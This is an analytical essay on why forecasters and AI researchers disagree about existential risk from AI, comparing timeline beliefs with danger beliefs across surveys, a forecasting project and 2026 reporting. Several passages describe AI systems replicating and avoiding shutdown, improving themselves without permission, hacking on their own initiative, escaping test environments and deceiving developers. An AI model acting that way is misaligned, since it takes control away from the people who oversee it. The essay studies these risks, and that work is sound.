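The groups disagreed most about when AI would displace humans as the main force determining the future and have at least as much power over people as people had over other species in 2023. The concerned group's median date was 2045 and the sceptics' was 2450. Three of the eleven sceptics answered "never".

The sceptics expected powerful AI this century but thought it would take another 350 years to take over from us. They argued that a long tail of important tasks would still need humans, as has happened with self-driving cars, and that physical abilities would lag behind cognitive ones. They also thought that AI might run out of useful training data and that firms or governments might choose not to deploy it. Much of this amounts to expecting a slow takeoff.

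Some of the gap in risk could come from this disagreement. If each group thought displacement was equally likely in every year from 2023 until it happened, the sceptics' median date of 2450 would imply a chance of about 12% by 2100, and the concerned group's median of 2045 would imply about 91%. Dividing each group's estimate of catastrophe by its chance of displacement gives a risk, conditional on displacement by 2100, of 1% for the sceptics and 22% for the concerned group. On that assumption, the difference in dates explains a factor of about eight in the gap and leaves a factor of about twenty unexplained.

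Even the factor of eight probably doesn't reflect timing alone. A sceptic who expects people to keep AI in check will for that reason give a late date, or none, for losing control of events to AI, and that loss of control is close to what many concerned participants feared. Still, dates clearly mattered to some sceptics. One, whom Rosenberg and colleagues call James, said his view would be "substantially different if we were talking about the 22nd, 23rd, or 24th century".

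### Bad outcomes over a thousand years

James's remark suggests that the two groups might see the same danger and place it in different centuries. At a participant's suggestion, the institute asked about a cluster of bad outcomes from AI over the next thousand years, and the totals were surprisingly close:

| Period | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| Before 2100 | 35% | 7.6% |
| 2100 to 2200 | 3% | 12% |
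| 2200 to 3023 | 1% | 20% |
| At any time in the next 1,000 years | 40% | 30% |

(The sceptics' figures for the three periods add up to 39.6%, not 30%, because these are medians of separate answers.)

These figures look like good evidence for the timing claim, but the cluster includes much more than extinction. It also covers AI causing the population to fall by more than half, and AI leaving the median person's well-being below 4 out of 10. The institute asked about each outcome separately for the period up to 2100:

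| Outcome by 2100 | Concerned | Sceptics |
|---|---|---|
| People deliberately use AI to cause extinction | 0.5% | 0.03% |
| AI intentionally causes extinction | 12% | 0.02% |
| AI causes extinction by accident or as a side effect | 3% | 0.01% |
| Population falls by more than half, without extinction | 5% | 1% |
| Very low well-being, mainly because people misuse AI | 2% | 4% |
| Very low well-being that nobody intended | 1% | 2.5% |

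Extinction makes up about two-thirds of the concerned group's total and less than 1% of the sceptics'. The sceptics' biggest worry was people using AI to do great harm, for example by building a global surveillance state, and they thought this twice as likely as the concerned group did. The two groups' estimates of the chance that AI would intentionally cause extinction differed by a factor of hundreds.

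The figures for later centuries cover the whole cluster, so they don't show how much of the sceptics' 12% and 20% is extinction. If extinction's share stays roughly what it is before 2100, it accounts for very little of those figures, and the sceptics expect a different and milder kind of harm, spread over a longer period. If extinction makes up most of the risk once AI is far more powerful, some sceptics are closer to B than their estimates for 2100 suggest.

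The difficulty of killing everyone also explains part of the gap. When the institute asked about AI killing more than 60% of humanity within a five-year period before 2100, the median was 32% among the worried forecasters and 1% among the sceptics. That ratio is much smaller than the one for existential catastrophe, but the disagreement is still very large.

Several sceptics thought the problem deserved attention even though their risk estimates were low. One said that a 1% risk was high by the group's standards. Another thought governments should respond in the same way to a 1% chance of losing 60% of humanity as to a 25% chance, since both were far too high. People with views like these may put the probability a hundred times lower than the concerned group does and still agree that somebody should be working on the problem now.

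### The search for cruxes

Participants also looked for questions whose answers would change their estimates, nearly all of which would be settled by 2030. They and the institute's staff came up with about 250 ideas. The institute turned the best into forecasting questions and scored each by how much a person should expect its answer to change their view.

Suppose Alice puts the risk of catastrophe at 20%. She thinks there is a 35% chance that AI will replicate itself and avoid shutdown by 2030, and says her estimate would rise to 28% if that happened. If it doesn't happen, her estimate must fall to 15.7%, because the two possible future estimates, weighted by their probabilities, have to average 20%.

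The institute then measured how far each answer would move her, using Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If q is her current estimate and r is the new one, the divergence is:

r × log(r/q) + (1 − r) × log((1 − r)/(1 − q))

Weighting the two results by 35% and 65% gives a score of 0.0045 (using base-10 logarithms). The maximum score is about 0.22, for a question whose answer would let Alice know for certain whether the catastrophe happens. Her question scores about 2% of that, which made it one of the better ones for the concerned group.

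#### News about speed and news about danger

These are the median answers to five of the questions. For each group, the first figure is the chance of the event by 2030, and the second is the risk of catastrophe by 2100 if the event happens.

| Event by 2030 | Sceptics: chance | Sceptics: risk | Concerned: chance | Concerned: risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI reliably writes over 10,000 lines of bug-free code | 70% | 0.12% | 65% | 25% |
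| AI, unasked, writes and deploys software better than itself at writing AI | 2% | 0.21% | 10% | 30% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and avoid shutdown | 1% | 1.0% | 25% | 25% |
| AI, acting on its own, heavily influences a democratic election | 0.3% | 1.0% | 2% | 20% |
| AI causes two disasters, the second much larger | 0.25% | 1.3% | 5% | 17% |

The median sceptic initially put the risk at 0.1%. Better AI coding barely changed that estimate, and AI improving AI without permission only doubled it. Evidence that AI could resist control or kill large numbers of people raised it at least tenfold. Faster growth in the American economy made no difference to the median person in either group. We would expect this pattern from people who mainly doubt the danger, whereas someone like B should respond strongly to signs that advanced AI is close.

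The separation isn't clean, because an AI that can evade shutdown is also more capable than the sceptics expected by 2030. The individual figures are unstable too. When concerned participants spent about ten minutes on the question about two disasters, their median risk estimate was 37%, well above their starting point. When they spent about an hour on a near-identical version, it was 17%, below their starting point. People may also be poor judges of what will change their minds. Concerned participants often expected new policies to make little difference to their estimates, but several lowered them substantially during the project when policymakers began paying attention.

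#### Why the best crux was so weak

The question that did most to bring the groups together was whether METR, or a similar organisation, would conclude by the end of 2030 that leading models can plan their own replication, acquire resources and avoid deactivation outside the laboratory. It was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of one sceptic and one concerned participant. Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate its effect with the pair in the middle of the range, whom they call Blake and Yael:

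| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (concerned) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current estimate | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| If evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| If they don't | 0.20% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Blake put the chance that evaluators would find these abilities at 15%, and Yael put it at 31.5%. Combining the two gives about 22%, which makes the expected gap after 2030 about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On the institute's logarithmic measure, the question removes 5.35% of the disagreement.

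If evaluators found the abilities, Blake's view would hardly change and the gap between Blake and Yael would widen. The two would probably end up closer, but only because Yael would become a little less worried if seven years passed without such a finding.

A weak result was partly unavoidable. Someone who puts the risk at 0.1% can't consistently give more than a 10% chance of later raising it to 1%, because a higher chance would by itself put their current estimate above 0.1%. One sceptic noticed this problem in their own forecasts. They thought there was an even chance that events in the next seven years would change their estimate, almost certainly upwards, and concluded that their current number must be too low.

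The institute may also have missed better questions, and it didn't ask what people would think if several surprising events happened together. A sceptic who would dismiss any one of the events in the table might react very differently if three of them happened in the same year.

### Different starting points

Both groups agreed that extraordinary claims need extraordinary evidence, but disagreed about which claims were extraordinary. The sceptics thought it extraordinary to claim that AI would wipe out a species that has survived for hundreds of thousands of years. The concerned group thought this of the claim that humans would stay safe alongside something much smarter than themselves, since many large mammals died out on most continents after humans arrived.

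A concerned participant called Teshi described the sceptics' approach as "default-success" and her own side's as "default-failure".

This difference can matter more than any fact about AI. If extinction requires five independent things to go wrong, each with an even chance, the risk is about 3%. If survival instead requires five such things to go right, the risk is about 97%. The sceptics left out the second argument when they summarised the concerned group's case, so the two sides may have understood each other less well on the point that mattered most.

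The sceptics also distrusted long theoretical arguments and tended to assume that the world changes slowly. That assumption makes rapid transformation seem unlikely and leads people to expect time to notice and correct problems. A sceptic who gave it up would probably both expect transformative AI sooner and give a higher estimate of the risk if it arrives.

Commenters on the Forecasting Research Institute's summary questioned whether this is a general difference in worldview. One said that the concerned group might trust long arguments only when the subject is AI, which would look like special pleading. Another replied that anyone who predicts a break with history has to explain why it will happen, whatever kind of argument they normally prefer. A third thought the concerned group's failure to persuade people with good forecasting records was strong evidence against its case. That argument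 would be more persuasive if those records covered questions like this one, but most evidence on forecasting skill comes from geopolitical questions that resolve within two years.

Neither group put much trust in the other's judgement. Among the questions that would be resolved by 2030, the most informative for the sceptics was whether superforecasters would become more worried. For the concerned group, it was whether at least three of five named alignment researchers, including Christiano and Shah, would halve their estimates. The median sceptic wouldn't have changed their forecast if the researchers had done so.

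### Developments since the project

According to You On AI Field Guide's *Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, a September 2025 follow-up found that the tournament's superforecasters had given only a 9.7% probability to benchmark results that had since occurred. Most of the sceptics in the 2023 project were superforecasters from that tournament, so they may well have expected powerful AI too late. Correcting this wouldn't by itself bring them close to the concerned group. If a sceptic became certain that powerful AI would arrive by 2100 and changed nothing else, their risk estimate would rise from 0.12% to 0.13%.

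Most of the project's questions resolve in 2030, though some could do so sooner. One asked whether a developer would try to disable one of its own expensive systems after the system sought power, for example by hacking on its own initiative. The sceptics put the chance at 5% and the concerned group at 30%. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026, which fits the hacking example, but whether OpenAI's response counts as disabling a system depends on how strictly the judges read the question.

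By 2030 it should be clear which group forecast the first seven years better. Rosenberg and colleagues leave open how much that should increase trust in the same group's estimate for 2100. A good record on benchmarks and regulation would be decent evidence about timing, but much weaker evidence about whether people would stay in charge once a system outperforms them at nearly everything.

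## How opinions changed as the expected dates came closer

The forecasters in the 2023 project had to guess how future news would change their minds, but AI researchers have since had plenty of real news about timing. Between the summer of 2022 and December 2024, the year by which they gave high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) a 50% chance of arriving moved from 2060 to 2042. Over the same period, AI Impacts repeatedly asked them about the danger from AI and how much effort safety research deserves.

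If most unworried researchers were like B, who accepts the danger but expects it late, their estimates of the danger should have stayed about the same, because those estimates never depended on the date. Their support for starting work now should have risen, mostly after 2022, when the expected date began moving closer rapidly. If most of them doubted the danger, neither their estimates nor their support should have changed much.

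### Estimates of the danger

AI Impacts asks about extreme outcomes in two ways, and people often mix up the results. In one question, it asks respondents to assume that HLMI will exist at some point and divide 100% among five long-run outcomes, from extremely good to "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)". The answers come close to measuring risk conditional on HLMI. In its general extinction question, it asks, without mentioning HLMI, how likely future AI advances are to cause human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment.

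When respondents assumed HLMI would exist, the median probability they gave to an "extremely bad" outcome was 5% in 2016, 2022 and 2023. Both the timing claim and the view that most researchers doubted the danger all along predict this result, so it isn't evidence for one over the other. It does suggest that a year of startling progress didn't convince the typical researcher that HLMI was more dangerous than they had thought.

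A median can hide large changes in the answers, though. In AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI*, the mean probability of an "extremely bad" outcome was 14%, well above the median, because some respondents gave very high figures. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* reports a mean of 9% in 2023. The share of respondents who gave at least 10% also fell, from 48% to 38%. Both figures fell while the expected date came 13 years closer.

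McAleese's guess would imply the opposite. If each year of alignment research lowers the risk by one percentage point, losing 13 years of it should add 13 points. Researchers may not think safety depends much on the number of years available to prepare, or governments' new interest in regulating AI may have reassured them. But the average for extremely good outcomes fell slightly too, so many people may just have moved towards moderate answers. The larger sample in 2023 probably doesn't explain the change, since respondents from the newly added venues held similar opinions to those from the original two.

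Researchers also kept nearly the same view of takeoff speed. In all three surveys, the median respondent gave a 20% chance that technological progress would speed up dramatically within two years of HLMI, and an 80% chance that it would within thirty. Alexander thought disagreements over how quickly to act came mostly from different views of takeoff speed. If he was right, expecting HLMI sooner may not have changed many researchers' main reason for waiting.

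Portfolio reports that the median answer to the general extinction question rose from 5% in 2023 to 10% in the latest survey, in December 2024, when the mean was 18.3%. The real change was probably modest. In 2023, 47% of respondents to this question had already given at least 10%, and an increase of only a few percentage points in that share can move the median from 5% to 10%. Across all three versions of the extinction question, 51% of respondents in December 2024 gave at least 10%, compared with between 41% and 51% for the separate versions in 2023.

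Even a modest rise counts slightly against the timing claim. The general question has no deadline, so B shouldn't raise their answer just because the expected date has moved from 2060 to 2042. Those who did raise their answers presumably came to see advanced AI as more dangerous, or thought people would have less time to make it safe. A few may have stopped believing that it would never arrive.

The answers to the two questions can't be combined to show that researchers' estimate of the risk stayed at 5% from 2016 to 2023 and then doubled. The 10% figure is also easy to overstate, because the survey question covers futures in which people survive but permanently lose power, as well as extinction. In TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), for example, Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which campaigns against building superintelligence with current methods, describes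 the median view as roughly a 10% chance that the technology "kills us all if we keep building it".

### Support for safety research

The closest thing in the AI Impacts surveys to a measure of support for acting now is the question about whether society should give safety research more priority:

| Period | 50% date for HLMI | Share wanting more priority for safety research |
|---|---|---|
| 2016 to 2022 | 1 year earlier | 49% to 68% |
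| 2022 to 2023 | 13 years earlier | 68% to 70% |
| 2023 to December 2024 | 5 years earlier | 70% to 72% |

Support rose by 23 points, 19 of them while the expected date hardly changed. Few people answered this question in the early surveys (167 in 2016 and 263 in 2022), but the rise is too large to be due to chance.

Something other than the date must explain most of it. Over the same six years, researchers came to see Russell's problem as more important and harder to solve, and the median probability they gave to an extremely good outcome from HLMI fell from 20% to 10%. These shifts seem closer to a change of mind about the danger than about timing.

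The small rise in 2023 is more surprising because it came with an earlier expected date and followed the launch of ChatGPT, two widely signed open letters about AI safety, and the first serious moves by many governments to regulate AI. If researchers had been held back mainly by the expectation of a long wait, all this should have had a visible effect. The measured rise was two points, but given the sample sizes, the true change could have been about six points higher or lower, so a moderate effect is possible.

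A defender of the timing claim could reasonably reply that respondents compare the priority they want for safety research with the priority it already has. If society did more safety research in 2023 than in 2022, someone who gave the same answer in both years wanted more of it in 2023. The defender could add that many people like B may already have supported more research by 2022, so those left to persuade were mostly people who doubted the danger.

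The best reply is that the early part of the forecast changed little. Between 2022 and 2023, the 50% date moved 13 years earlier, but the 10% date moved only two, from 2029 to 2027. Someone who decides when to start by looking at the chance of early arrival therefore learned little from the change. But this reply creates another problem for the popular account of sceptics, because researchers as a group already gave HLMI a 10% chance of arriving within seven years in 2022. Anyone who accepted that forecast and thought the danger was real had little reason to wait even then.

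Researchers' preferences about the speed of progress also changed little. In 2023, 35% said that slower progress over the next five years would make them most optimistic, and 39% said faster progress would. By December 2024, both figures were 34%. Support for "much slower" progress rose from 5% to 9%, although the total share who preferred slower progress did not grow.

### Prominent changes of mind

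AI Impacts surveys different people each time, so its averages can't show whether the researchers who moved their expected dates earlier also became more supportive of safety work. Individual researchers can explain why they changed their minds, but the famous ones are a poor sample because the press is more likely to cover a pioneer who begins to warn about extinction than one who stays unconcerned.

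Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of modern AI and chair of the International AI Safety Report, gives a reason close to the one B would give. International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes a TED talk in which he said that people had expected AI in "decades or centuries" but that it might be only a few years away. He has also compared AI with climate change, which left decades to respond. But he worries most about the development of systems that act on their own rather than just answer questions, and that worry would remain if progress slowed down.

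Geoffrey Hinton's estimate also combines the chance that superintelligence arrives with the danger if it does. In September 2026, according to International Business Times, he told the BBC that it wouldn't be unreasonable to put the risk of AI wiping out humanity in the next ten years at 10%, because "we've never created beings that may soon be smarter than us". Only the word "soon" in that explanation concerns timing. We can't tell from the 10% figure how likely he thinks superintelligence is within the decade. He could be certain it will arrive and put the risk from it at 10%, or give its arrival an even chance and put the risk at 20% if it does arrive. He has said that such numbers are wild guesses.

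#### Aaronson and the feasibility of the work

Scott Aaronson, a computer scientist known for his work on quantum computing, became aware of the AI alignment community around 2006 but kept it at arm's length for a different reason. He recalled his old objection in *My AI Safety Lecture for UT Effective Altruism* in November 2022, while on leave at OpenAI. Even if he agreed that a superintelligent AI might one day decide to kill everyone, and that people would be powerless to stop it, he would ask, "What do you want me to do about it?"

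He thought that progress in any science requires either experiments or a rigorous mathematical theory, and that alignment had neither. Without one of these, researchers can't tell when they have gone wrong, and they may end up working on whatever their most influential colleagues call important.

GPT-3 and the image generator DALL-E gave researchers systems on which they could try out safety measures and see what worked, though Aaronson didn't think either was in any danger of destroying the world. In his 2023 slides, *Reform AI Alignment*, he advised starting where you can make progress, whatever risk you're worried about.

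His expectations about timing also changed. He remembers thinking that Ray Kurzweil's old prediction, that enough computing power would more or less produce human-level intelligence by itself, was the stupidest thesis he had ever heard. By 2022 he thought Kurzweil had been far more right than most people expected. GPT-3 made advanced AI look closer and safety work look feasible, so it is hard to say how much each contributed to his change of opinion.

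Still, Aaronson emphasizes feasibility, and his case fits the deferral argument better than the popular claim about dates. B wants to wait until systems are close enough to study, and Aaronson joined in at about that point. Even if he had expected superintelligence within ten years, he could still have asked what he was supposed to do while nobody could run an experiment or prove a theorem about making it safe.

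In his 2022 blog post *Reform AI Alignment*, Aaronson places himself in a "Reform" camp, as opposed to an "Orthodox" camp that mainly fears an AI that deceives people and then destroys them. The Reform camp worries at least as much about people using powerful AI as a weapon. It also expects the danger to build up slowly, with well-informed people seeing it decades ahead but failing to get everyone to cooperate.

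One reader replied with an almost pure version of the deferral argument. He thought the risk was unlikely to exist for decades, possibly centuries, and would then have features that nobody studying it in 2022 had anticipated. Aaronson answered that OpenAI had already needed a safety team to stop GPT-3 and DALL-E 2 from producing racist abuse, violent images and bad medical advice. That need is a good reason for AI companies to employ safety teams, but it doesn't show that the reader was wrong about superintelligence. Daniel Kokotajlo made a similar point from the opposite side when he asked how studying DALL-E's failures would help anyone align a much more capable system that might be deceiving them.

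#### Sceptics who have not come round

In 2015 LeCun called an AI uprising "very unlikely and very far in the future". In November 2026 he still argued that people exaggerate the risk of an unstoppable AI takeover, according to TVW. He thinks the biggest danger is that a few organisations will control AI, because AI will shape nearly all the information people receive. He also dismisses percentage estimates of extinction risk as gut feelings.

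LeCun's view of the danger has barely changed. None of his recent objections depends on human-level AI being far off. Ng's remarks about overpopulation on Mars can't show how he responded to the change in expected dates, because he made them between 2015 and 2017, before those dates began to move closer.

Some other critics have become worried about AI without becoming worried about extinction. Mediafax's *De la accidente nucleare la pierderea locurilor de muncă*, a summary of a WIRED article from November 2026, describes several. Heidy Khlaaf, a former OpenAI safety specialist, fears that unreliable models could cause catastrophic failures if people use them to run nuclear facilities. She says people often discuss human extinction without quantifiable evidence. Sayash Kapoor expects AI to give cyberattackers a temporary advantage over the next few years. Both think there are serious problems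 to deal with now, without relying on the case for an AI takeover.

### Opinion in 2026

By the summer of 2026, more than 1,200 employees of AI companies had signed a letter, "Pacing the Frontier", because they wanted governments to prepare for a slowdown, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). They asked the American government to support an international effort to develop the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development".

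According to Fortune (2026), one of their central concerns was that two risks could make each other worse. The first was recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems take over much of the work of designing their successors and do it faster than people could. The second was that those systems might be misaligned without their developers noticing until the systems had more autonomy.

Recursive self-improvement is largely about how soon transformative AI arrives, while misalignment is about how dangerous it would be. Someone who feared misalignment but expected decades of slow progress could sign the letter later, while someone who expected rapid progress but trusted the systems would have less reason to sign. The letter's request is mainly about lead time, because governments would have to develop the tools for a slowdown before needing them. The number of signatures doesn't show what share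 of employees agreed. Axios attributes the momentum for a slowdown to a summer of unsettling leaps in AI capabilities, which could have changed people's views of both the timing and the danger.

Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote in September that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring" well enough to keep scaling responsibly at full speed for much longer. Jacob Coxon, who had worked on training models at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned the same month and warned that people building AI sincerely believe it could kill everyone by the end of the decade.

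Paul Christiano was fairly optimistic in 2019 but now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term (Chivers, 2026, *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*). He was already concerned enough to work on the problem in 2019, and the clearest change is in how soon he expects the danger.

When Dean Ball opposed SB 1047, California's AI safety bill, he saw no persuasive argument against waiting for evidence. Axios now describes him as OpenAI's head of strategic futures and the writer of a personal essay about AI agents that earn money, buy their own computing power and operate beyond human control. Ball evidently now takes such agents seriously as a possibility, but this doesn't mean he has changed his mind about when governments should regulate.

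Other researchers have given numbers. Some of these come from *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) and the rest from International Business Times:

| Who | Estimate | What it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Geoffrey Hinton | About 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Evan Hubinger, Anthropic | Over 10% | Human extinction within a decade |
| Dario Amodei, Anthropic | 10–25% | Civilisational catastrophe |
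| Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind | About 50% | Human extinction, with no date given |
| Marcus Williams, OpenAI | 70% (reported) | Human extinction within three years, without regulation or a coordinated slowdown |

These estimates aren't comparable, and most reveal little about why the people who gave them disagree. Williams's is an exception. If advanced AI is the cause, a 70% chance of extinction within three years requires at least a 70% chance that such AI arrives by then and at least a 70% chance that it kills everyone, so he must hold extreme views on both timing and danger. Hubinger links his concern to timing, since he fears superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, which he says is happening faster than Anthropic had thought. But he also says the company doesn't yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence.

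People at these companies may also differ from researchers in general. Hubinger's colleague Samuel Marks says that more senior employees are more concerned, whereas AI Impacts found in 2023 that seniority made little difference to how likely researchers thought an extremely bad outcome was.

#### Researchers and the public

The majority in favor of slowing or stopping that Sandle reported in November appears to come from Cybernews's October poll. According to Playtech, 39.2% of the researchers in that poll wanted slower development of frontier AI and another 15.7% wanted a temporary pause, for a total of 54.9%. "Stopping" therefore meant a temporary pause.

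That is much higher than the 34% who preferred slower progress in the AI Impacts survey of December 2024. Tech Brew (2025) reported in April on another survey, in which four in ten AI researchers said that AI shouldn't be developed as quickly as possible and 29% said it should. But the three surveys used different wording and samples. For example, Cybernews asked what should happen to frontier AI, while AI Impacts asked what speed of progress worldwide would make people most optimistic. A poll of 103 people also has a margin of error of about ten points either way.

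If the rise in support for slowing down is real, it may be the best survey evidence for the timing claim. Alliancy's *L'IA menace-t-elle l'humanité ?* reports that just over four in ten of Cybernews's respondents put the chance of an AI-caused catastrophe this century at 10% or more. In December 2024, 51% of AI Impacts' respondents put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more. So support for slowing down seems to have grown without any sign that estimates of the danger grew too, which is roughly what we would expect if many researchers resembled B.

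Another good explanation is that many of the Cybernews respondents who wanted a slowdown were thinking of cyberattacks or lost jobs. Asked about the biggest risk of the next ten years, 37.9% named misuse by people, 28.2% named effects on society such as economic disruption and the concentration of power, and only 20.4% named misaligned AI. The respondents also answered after months of news about AI agents escaping their test environments and companies pausing work, so the poll can't separate the effect of closer dates from the effect of visible failures.

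Some risks look urgent however far away HLMI is. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), 272 experts rated 24 kinds of AI risk in late 2025. For 18 of these risks, they saw more than a 10% chance of a catastrophic outcome by 2030 if people carried on as usual. Examples of such an outcome were over a million deaths or more than $100 billion in financial losses. Either could happen without HLMI, and both fall far short of extinction.

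The American public also favours slower AI development. *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast* (Ortutay and Sanders, 2026) reports an October poll in which 64% of adults said AI was developing too fast, 27% said the speed was about right and 8% said it was too slow. About eight in ten said it was very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control, but about as many said the same of protecting workers. A September poll in CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* also found that Americans wanted to slow AI development but not stop it. Neither poll shows whether people think advanced AI is close, or whether they would feel differently if it weren't.

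Researchers' estimates of the danger still differ widely, despite the news of recent years. Omni's *Forskare är splittrade kring risken för möjlig AI-katastrof* reports that Svenska Dagbladet asked 50 Nordic researchers and experts how likely advanced AI was to cause human extinction, or a comparable permanent loss of control, before 2050. Three mathematics professors at the same Swedish university put the chance at 60–80%. Others thought the risk was low and the evidence for it very weak, and a third group said that nobody knew enough to give a number.

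## People who agree about the date and disagree about the danger

People's expectations about when advanced AI will arrive don't reliably predict how worried they are about it. Some people expect AGI within a few years and see little danger in it, while others have called for work to start at once on a problem they placed decades away. Both positions would be rare if most of the disagreement were about arrival dates.

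### Four positions

| Position | Who | When they expected it | What they thought of the danger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soon, worried | Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland, 2025 | Median dates for strong AGI of 2030 and 2035 | It may be the greatest challenge humanity has ever faced |
| Soon, less worried | Rohin Shah, 2019 | About a 50% chance of AGI within 20 years | About a 90% chance that AI won't cause extinction by working against humans |
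| Late, worried | Nick Bostrom and Luke Muehlhauser, by 2015 | Human-level AI significantly later than 2040 | Serious enough that both ran organisations concerned with it |
| Late, less worried | Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, 2025 | People still better than AI at many jobs for at least 50 years | Catastrophe from misaligned AI is by far the most speculative risk |

The 2025 forecasts come from the Asterisk essay that Kokotajlo and Lifland wrote with Narayanan and Kapoor. Kokotajlo and Lifland's view of the danger comes from *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, which the AI Futures Project published earlier that year in reply to Narayanan and Kapoor.

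Shah is an awkward example, since he worked on AI safety and a 10% chance of extinction would alarm most people. Ajeya Cotra thinks that many people now expect AGI soon without worrying much, but she doesn't name any of them. The Cybernews poll suggests that there are many such people. Its results on dates and danger imply that at least about a quarter of respondents thought AGI was here or at most five years away but didn't give catastrophe this century a 10% chance.

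Some of them may have had a modest kind of AGI in mind. Cotra complains that people often water down the definition, especially those who expect AGI within a year or two. A person who thinks today's chatbots nearly qualify can expect AGI soon and see no great danger in it. The same person might not expect AI that outperforms the best people at virtually everything until much later.

Few people now seem to be both worried about advanced AI and confident that it is far off. None of the safety leaders surveyed in February 2026 gave a median date after 2045. But the AI Futures Project argues that the position is sensible, although its own members expect advanced AI much sooner. Narayanan and Kapoor compare planning for what lies beyond their forecasts to predicting electricity at the start of the industrial revolution. The project takes this to suggest a gap of 50 to 100 years, though it admits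 that this is a guess, and asks what people should do about a crisis that might be 25, 50, 100 or 200 years away. A late crisis would be a problem for our children instead of us. The project accepts that distant risks are harder to foresee and prevent, which makes early work less valuable, but thinks some basic steps are still worthwhile.

That is a good argument against doing nothing, but B could accept it and still oppose a large research programme. The arrival date can't explain why Bostrom and Muehlhauser were more worried than most researchers, though lead time or takeoff speed could.

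### Cotra's yardstick

Cotra defends the timing claim, starting from the same observation. In Planned Obsolescence, she recalls that a decade ago people argued over whether AGI was more than a century away or might come in as little as 20 years. Now even relative sceptics often expect it within ten years, yet they still aren't very worried. She attributes this to the very long gap they expect between AGI and a transformed world, which she counts as a disagreement about timelines.

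To measure the gap, she starts with the average speed of progress over the last 20 years or so in fields such as batteries, materials, robotics, industrial chemistry and spacecraft. She then measures how many years of progress, at that old human speed, these fields would make in each calendar year if AI became able to do all the intellectual work of their scientists and engineers in 2028.

People who expect a fast takeoff think AI will first improve itself, because AI research needs little besides software and computers. Cotra and Piper argue in *Continuous doesn't mean slow* that a lab whose AI could fully replace its staff could multiply its workforce 100,000 times. If those systems did AI research, they could produce vastly superhuman AI in under a year. Batteries and robots would hardly change during those months. The new AI would then need only months, weeks or days to create technology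 that would have taken people centuries.

On the slow view, AI can't speed up its own development very much until machines also do the physical work behind it. Progress then accelerates more gradually, and people outside the AI companies see signs of this before AI can completely replace scientists. The world still becomes unrecognisable within a few years. Cotra suspects that most sceptics expect what she calls no takeoff at all, because they think automated science would speed research up modestly or just stop it from slowing down.

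Cotra doesn't give a single multiplier for each case, so the ones below are invented to show how the yardstick works:

| Case | Years of progress per calendar year | Time to make a century of progress | Value of a six-month lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fast takeoff | 200 | 6 months | 100 years of technology |
| Slow takeoff | 20 | 5 years | 10 years of technology |
| No takeoff | 1.25 | 80 years | 7.5 months of technology |

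The last column shows why Cotra thinks this one number underlies so many other disagreements. A country with weapons a century ahead of its rivals' could probably impose its will on all of them, while a country seven and a half months ahead could not. An AI could drive us extinct if it could easily design both a plague and machines to keep itself running without people. Slowing AI down also looks much more attractive if it gives us a year or two to adjust to the technology of 2100 before the technology of 2200 arrives.

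### Whether a dispute about power is a dispute about timing

The table also shows that Cotra's translation works arithmetically, because any disagreement about speed can be restated as a disagreement about dates. Someone who expects no takeoff thinks a century's worth of progress will take until 2108, while someone who expects a fast takeoff thinks that much progress could happen by the end of 2028.

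There is also some evidence that takeoff speed matters as much as she says. Shah became far more pessimistic when AI Impacts asked him to assume a sudden jump in capability. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, an April 2025 conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says that "slow takeoff is core to my thinking".

But restating a belief as a date doesn't make it a belief about timing. B would change sides on learning that advanced AI was close, but a sceptic who expects no takeoff would have no reason to panic even if a company announced tomorrow that its AI could do all of science. To get the sceptic to expect a transformed world sooner, someone would have to persuade them that AI can do much more than they think, which is a large part of what the two sides were already arguing about.

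The translation also fails for anyone who thinks AI will never have that much power. If Cotra counted "never" as a very late date, it is hard to see how a sceptic could refute her.

Cotra's claim can be tested by asking sceptics how dangerous the transformation would be if it happened on the worried side's schedule. The 2023 forecasting project came close to doing this with economic output, which Cotra accepts as another important yardstick. Even assuming growth of more than 15% in a year by 2070, the median sceptic's estimate of the risk was about fifty times lower than the concerned group's. So for those sceptics, disagreement about when the economy takes off explains fairly little of the gap in risk estimates.

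Cotra could reasonably reply that 15% growth is too mild a test. An economy growing at that speed doubles in five years, which is extraordinary but far short of a century of new technology in six months. The sceptics might have changed their forecasts much more had they assumed her fast case. But some participants thought very rapid growth would make catastrophe less likely, so we can't assume that everyone finds a faster transformation more frightening.

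How takeoff is measured also matters. *What a compute centric framework says about AI takeoff* measures it by ability, as the time between AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks and AI that could readily automate all of them. Someone who thinks hospitals, factories and regulators would take decades to make use of what AI can do could expect a two-year takeoff in this sense and no takeoff in Cotra's.

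### AI as a normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, hold something close to that view. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argue that people should think of AI as they think of electricity or the internet, which changed the world enormously but gradually. They accept that AI's capabilities will probably increase indefinitely.

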